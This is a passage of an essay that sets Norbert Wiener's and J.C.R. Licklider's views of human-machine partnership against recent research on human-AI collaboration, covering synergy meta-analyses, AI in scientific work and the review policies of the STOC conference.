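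Samuel's argument is a good answer to the comparison with slaves and to Butler's prediction, which both suggest a machine with ambitions, but it does little to answer the rest of Wiener's case. The genies and talismans in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they do exactly what people ask, which is how Samuel said machines behave. The "subsidiary intentions" are also a problem for Samuel, because a machine can faithfully derive one from its instructions that the programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

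Wiener in effect replied to Samuel's article in *God & Golem, Inc.*, though he did not mention it. He granted that in one sense the designer builds in all the machine's intelligence. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the new habits of his checkers program, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a while it beat him rather consistently. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and later learned to win again with a little instruction and practice. The program therefore shows that a machine can surprise its maker, but it is weaker evidence for a lasting loss of control.

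Wiener and Samuel were closer on responsibility than their exchange suggests. Samuel could have agreed with what Wiener said about machines smarter than people in a 1964 *U.S. News & World Report* interview, "Machines Smarter Than Men?" Wiener said that if people let themselves fall behind, the result would be suicide, not assassination by the machine.

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised a calmer paper of Wiener's from the early 1950s as level-headed. He wrote that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. But Samuel also attributed Wiener's earlier calm partly to a belief that computers would remain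 far simpler than the brain, and he thought their progress had overturned that belief. If so, Wiener had a reason to become more worried as computers improved.

### A human critic for the machine

*God & Golem, Inc.* contains a proposal that Licklider might have written. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted machines to translate each other's documents, and no existing machine was reliable enough for anything important. Wiener thought a learning machine was the best hope, but it would need some measure of a good translation. He suggested a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, an independent machine translates it back, and someone who knows English checks that the meaning has survived. A good translation has to pass this test, but passing does not prove that a translation is good. Wiener saw no prospect of formal rules that could replace the human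 judge.

Wiener therefore wanted an expert translator to act as the machine's critic and teacher. The machine would offer several grammatical versions of a sentence, and the expert would choose the one that best fitted the sense. In time the machine might learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course. The translation office would still keep a trusted linguist, who could handle far more text than before. Wiener applied the same reasoning to medicine, where a machine might pick out useful signs for the doctor. If the machine completed the diagnosis alone, he expected "much ill health and many deaths" sooner or later.

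In this scheme, as in Licklider's paper, the machine does most of the work and the person judges it. The judging happens sentence by sentence, before mistakes can build up. Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected, so that "the feedback goes through us". He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. In 1940 he had recommended computers that ran without human intervention, but by 1964 he recommended intervention in all but the simplest cases.

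Wiener came close to Licklider even on nuclear war. In the 1964 interview he rejected machines that would tell a leader when to push the button, but he wanted systems that would show what would happen if the leader pushed it under many different circumstances, and when not to push it. Licklider had wanted much the same for his commander.

Wiener was less confident about the person. To act as a critic, the person had to know the subject, and nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He also thought that some people would be glad to hand over a decision to escape the blame for it, and he called the worst of them "gadget worshipers". He told U.S. News & World Report that people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases. The human partner in Licklider's paper, by contrast, wants to think and resents the clerical work that gets in the way.

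### Military money and shared computers

Wiener had acted on his distrust of other people's purposes well before 1960. When someone asked him for information about guided missiles after the war, he refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter around the beginning of 1947. He wrote that since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". His refusal fits the argument of 1960, because a weapon serves whatever purpose its owner has. It probably also kept him away from the military laboratories where Licklider first saw computers respond to people at once. But when asked in 1964 whether military decisions now required computers, Wiener said yes, and added that they could be used very unwisely.

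In the spring of 1961 both men took part in a lecture series on computers and management for MIT's centenary. The programme in Computers and Automation (1961), a trade magazine, listed Licklider as a discussant on 9 March and Wiener on 5 May, when the novelist C.P. Snow spoke. Greenberger (1962) collected the lectures in *Computers and the world of the future*. The organisers had scheduled Wiener and Licklider eight weeks apart, so the series gave them little chance to debate each other.

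Alan Perlis, who directed the computing centre at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the lecture that Licklider discussed. He wanted every student to use a computer from a console. A student would type about two characters a second, and the computer would need about 150 microseconds to deal with each, or 300 microseconds of every second. A hundred students' typing would therefore take up only 3% of the computer's time, leaving the rest for running their programs.

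Perlis wanted to put the student in the loop without letting him control the schedule, so that "he enters when permitted and leaves when told." His reason was expense, but his version of time-sharing still made people wait on the machine's timetable, even as it gave them a place at the console.

Licklider was soon able to fund such systems. In October 1962 he joined the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency to run its research on information processing. The armed forces wanted better ways to command and control their units. He argued that this was basically a problem of interaction between people and computers, and he put much of the money into time-sharing at universities and research companies. A time-sharing computer runs one user's program for a moment, stores it, and moves on to the next. If 20 people each get a tenth of a second, each waits just under two seconds between turns,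 and less when some of the others have stopped to think.

The best-known result was Project MAC at MIT, under Robert Fano, which planned for more than a hundred simultaneous users. The 1964 feature that carried Wiener's interview, published less than a month before he died, also quoted Fano. He thought that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that the most anyone could do was build dams to control the flow. Wiener agreed that nobody could take back the knowledge of how to build computers, but he did not think people had to use every machine they could build. He said they had held back from using new weapons before and could do so again.

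By 1968 Licklider had begun to write about the social effects of computers himself. That April he and Robert Taylor, who now ran Licklider's old Pentagon office, published "The Computer as a Communication Device". They expected networks to bring together people with common interests wherever they lived. People could look at the same model on their screens and change it together, and so find out where they had misunderstood one another. They thought the benefit to society would depend mainly on whether being on line was a privilege or a right. If only a favoured few had access, the network could widen existing differences in intellectual opportunity.

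This warning differed from Wiener's. Licklider and Taylor worried about people who would be left without the machines, while Wiener worried about what the machines would do for the people who had them. Universal access would address Licklider and Taylor's concern but could worsen Wiener's, since more people would be giving purposes to machines. They also differed about work. Wiener had told his interviewer that computers would take many more jobs and that society would have to stop valuing people by the jobs they did. Licklider and Taylor suggested, at least half in jest, that unemployment would disappear because the whole world would be busy debugging the network's software.

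## Human-AI collaboration measured against both views, up to December 2026

In October 1962, the month Licklider went to the Pentagon, the engineer Douglas Engelbart completed *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force on how computers could help people think. Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect working at a screen three feet wide. The architect decides what to build, while the computer, which Engelbart called the architect's "clerk", redraws the hillside as he digs into it, looks things up in catalogues, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

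### Later readers of Licklider and Wiener

Engelbart credited Licklider with "the most general clear case for the modern computer" as a close working partner, and with the phrase "man-computer symbiosis". He also noticed that planning and supervising use up the same limited talent as the work itself, a problem Licklider had mostly passed over. Engelbart compared a person doing complex work to a chain of contractors and subcontractors, who must all restudy the job whenever the plan changes.

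His report also mentions "synnoetics", a word coined by Fein for people and machines cooperating in a system with more mental power than its components. Researchers now use "human-AI synergy" to mean that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces the promise of such synergy to Licklider, and *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026) cites him for the idea that people and computers have complementary strengths.

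Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, place Licklider in a tradition running from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby to Engelbart, which they contrast with research that aims to replace human intelligence. Their contrast is sharper than Licklider's own, since he proposed symbiosis only as an interim stage. They mention Ashby in this short history but not Wiener, whose meetings Licklider attended.

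In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) interprets Licklider as proposing a "co-equal" partnership and Engelbart as wanting a tool. But when Licklider wrote that people should think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", he was explaining how closely the two should work together, not who should be in charge. In his division of work, which Tong also quotes, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and make the final judgement. Licklider called the human contributions "leading" and gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Engelbart described much the same relationship, with a human who sets the goals and a computer that acts as a clerk. Tong also calls Engelbart's vision independent of Licklider's, which is hard to reconcile with Engelbart's acknowledgement of Licklider,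 although Engelbart named a 1945 article by Vannevar Bush as an earlier stimulus.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, later quoted Wiener. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell opened their paper "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" with his warning that we should be sure the purpose put into the machine is the one we want. They described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. This gives the robot a reason to watch and learn and the person a reason to teach. Russell quoted the warning again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he argued that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

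The 2016 paper gives practical form to Wiener's demand that the two partners communicate fully about their purpose. But its opening quotation omits the middle of his sentence, where he explains that the machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene. A robot that learns a person's goals perfectly could still leave that person unable to follow what it is doing.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

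In his summary, Licklider expected the partnership to work "much more effectively than man alone". In his introduction he went further, hoping that it would think "as no human brain has ever thought" and process data in a way no existing machine approached, which is close to a claim of synergy. The two claims need different tests, because a weak chess player who sometimes overrules a strong program will probably play better than he would alone but worse than the program.

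Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

The human-AI pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever partner did better alone, with a g of −0.23. If the better partner averages 70 points and the standard deviation is 10, a g of −0.23 means the pair averages about 67.7.

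Pairs showed a loss on decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options (−0.27), and a gain on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (+0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out that the gain was due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Pairs showed synergy when the person was better than the AI (+0.46) and did worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on two tasks, on each of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, and pairs scored 69%. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and pairs 90%.

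If the person and the machine made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). By this rough estimate, the reviews left plenty of room for synergy, but people seem to have been bad at judging when to believe the machine. The 2024 paper suggests that people who are worse at a task may also be worse at making that judgment.

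These experiments barely tested the partnership Licklider had in mind. In most of the decision tasks, the AI offered a complete answer and a person accepted or rejected it, whereas Licklider wanted the computer to prepare the material for a human decision. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22, but they produced only four results, too few to support a firm conclusion.

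*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cautions that the experiments mostly used classifiers and came before the leading language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone partly answered this objection in *AutoAnalysis* with an analysis of 420 papers, all on generative AI.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
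| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The later synergy figure is lower, but the margins of error overlap, so there is no clear evidence that collaboration has got worse or better. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger models could make synergy harder to reach, since the person would have to add something to what a better model can do alone.

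One result in the 2026 analysis favours Licklider's view. Human-AI pairs that divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks, tended to show more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies in which pairs divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Wiener's work suggests that the results were also poor because most participants got no feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session without being told the right answers, so they could not learn when the AI was reliable. Participants were told the outcomes in only 10 of the 74 studies. Synergy averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it,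 though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, at about 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help little, or even do some harm, if nobody can check it against what happened. But none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so Berger and colleagues could not show that feedback caused the difference.

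There are also clear cases of synergy. In data-science problems from particular industries and fields, *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) found that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The AI loaded data, wrote routine code and tried approaches, while people chose what to try, judged when a result was unsatisfactory and framed the next instruction. This division of work is very close to the partnership Licklider described, and the report is probably the best recent evidence for it. However, it dates from March 2026, and the AI's share of such work has been growing quickly.

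In medical diagnosis, mixed groups of doctors and AI systems did better than groups of only doctors or only AI systems on more than 2,100 written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. People and machines made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out when researchers combined their answers. Licklider would have recognised the value of "dissimilar organisms", but he expected synergy to come from close interaction, which combining separate answers does not require.

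### The division of work in science

Licklider complained that preparation took up about 85% of his thinking time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about 17% of a 40-hour week. If Licklider's estimate held for that whole week and computers took over all the preparation, they would free 34 hours. The comparison is crude, since Licklider recorded only himself and the scientists were estimating their own savings, but it suggests that AI has so far removed a modest part of the preparation he described.

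The scientists spent most of the time they saved on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory, which may explain part of the backlog. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that researchers spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output.

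Licklider left evaluation to people, so he could have expected it to take more of their time. He seems not to have expected it to become a bottleneck, because in his own work he could evaluate a graph in a few seconds once it was ready. Engelbart's contractors are a better guide to the situation of a scientist who now has to supervise a fast and productive assistant.

Licklider also assigned humans the task of asking questions, which scientists have begun to share with AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about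 a third of their requests, though they may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

AI systems can still have trouble finding the right question. Licklider quoted Poincaré on this difficulty in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI had to discover the law governing a small artificial system by choosing what to measure. If its early measurements missed a narrow feature, a smooth curve fitted the data well and the AI had no reason to look further. In all 10 trials where the model Sonnet 5.5 measured enough places to expose the feature, it recovered the true law. The system had only three variables and the AI could not run code, so the experiment isolates the difficulty but does not show how often it occurs in real research.

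A result from November 2026 went much further beyond Licklider's division of work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm uses no random choices and runs in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links roughly doubles the work. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

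Licklider had expected people to form the hypotheses and to "think of mechanisms, procedures, and models", but on this problem the machine did that. People still set the goal, decided what would count as success and evaluated the results. They also did some of the tidying up that he would have given to the computer.

The case shows that a machine can do the creative part of a major piece of research. It is a poor guide to how much human help machines need in other fields, because the goal here was decades old and a proof is either right or wrong. Biologists and town planners often have to work out what counts as success as they go.

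*AutoAnalysis* itself shows how small the human share of evaluation can become. Vaccaro and two colleagues chose the question and fixed the criteria and main analyses in advance. AI agents then screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and a second AI agent, from a different model family, checked more. The authors describe their own checks as small and ask for larger independent ones.

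No controlled experiment has yet tested Licklider's whole division of work. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) proposes a suitable experiment that would randomly assign different stages of research to people or AI and compare the results for quality, productivity and variety.

### Results that arrive before understanding

Licklider objected to handing a computer a problem and getting the answer a week later. Some scientists now expect to work in a somewhat similar way by choice. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that researchers will start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses that their AI agents ran overnight, then adjust the agents' direction. Unlike the computers of 1960, these agents can handle many cases that nobody foresaw. But the researcher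 still corrects them only once a day, so an agent that takes one step a minute will take 480 steps in an eight-hour night before anyone checks its work.

Wiener feared that people would understand what a fast machine was doing too late for their criticism to be useful. An AI agent's overnight analysis is a mild case, since the researcher can discard it in the morning and lose little besides computing time. The danger grows if the agent has also sent messages, spent money or used up laboratory samples.

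Theoretical computer science offers a more direct sign that understanding can fall behind. The programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, wrote in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

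The committee's statement is good evidence that experts see the problem in their own field, but it doesn't show how many authors fail to understand their papers. The number of submissions doesn't show this either, because AI also helps people who understand their work write more. Khanna, Putterman and Song, for instance, had to understand the AI's ideas to simplify them. They understood them after the discovery but before publication, early enough for criticism to be useful.

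Wiener would have recognised the order of events, in which the machine finishes first and people work to understand the result afterwards. But a badly understood paper is not the loss of control he described, because other people can study it for years and it does little harm until someone relies on it.

STOC responded by making people show that they have caught up. For 2027, it allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but it limits each author to five submissions, makes the submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Being able to explain the work is a reasonable but imperfect sign of understanding it, because an author can rehearse the explanation with an AI.
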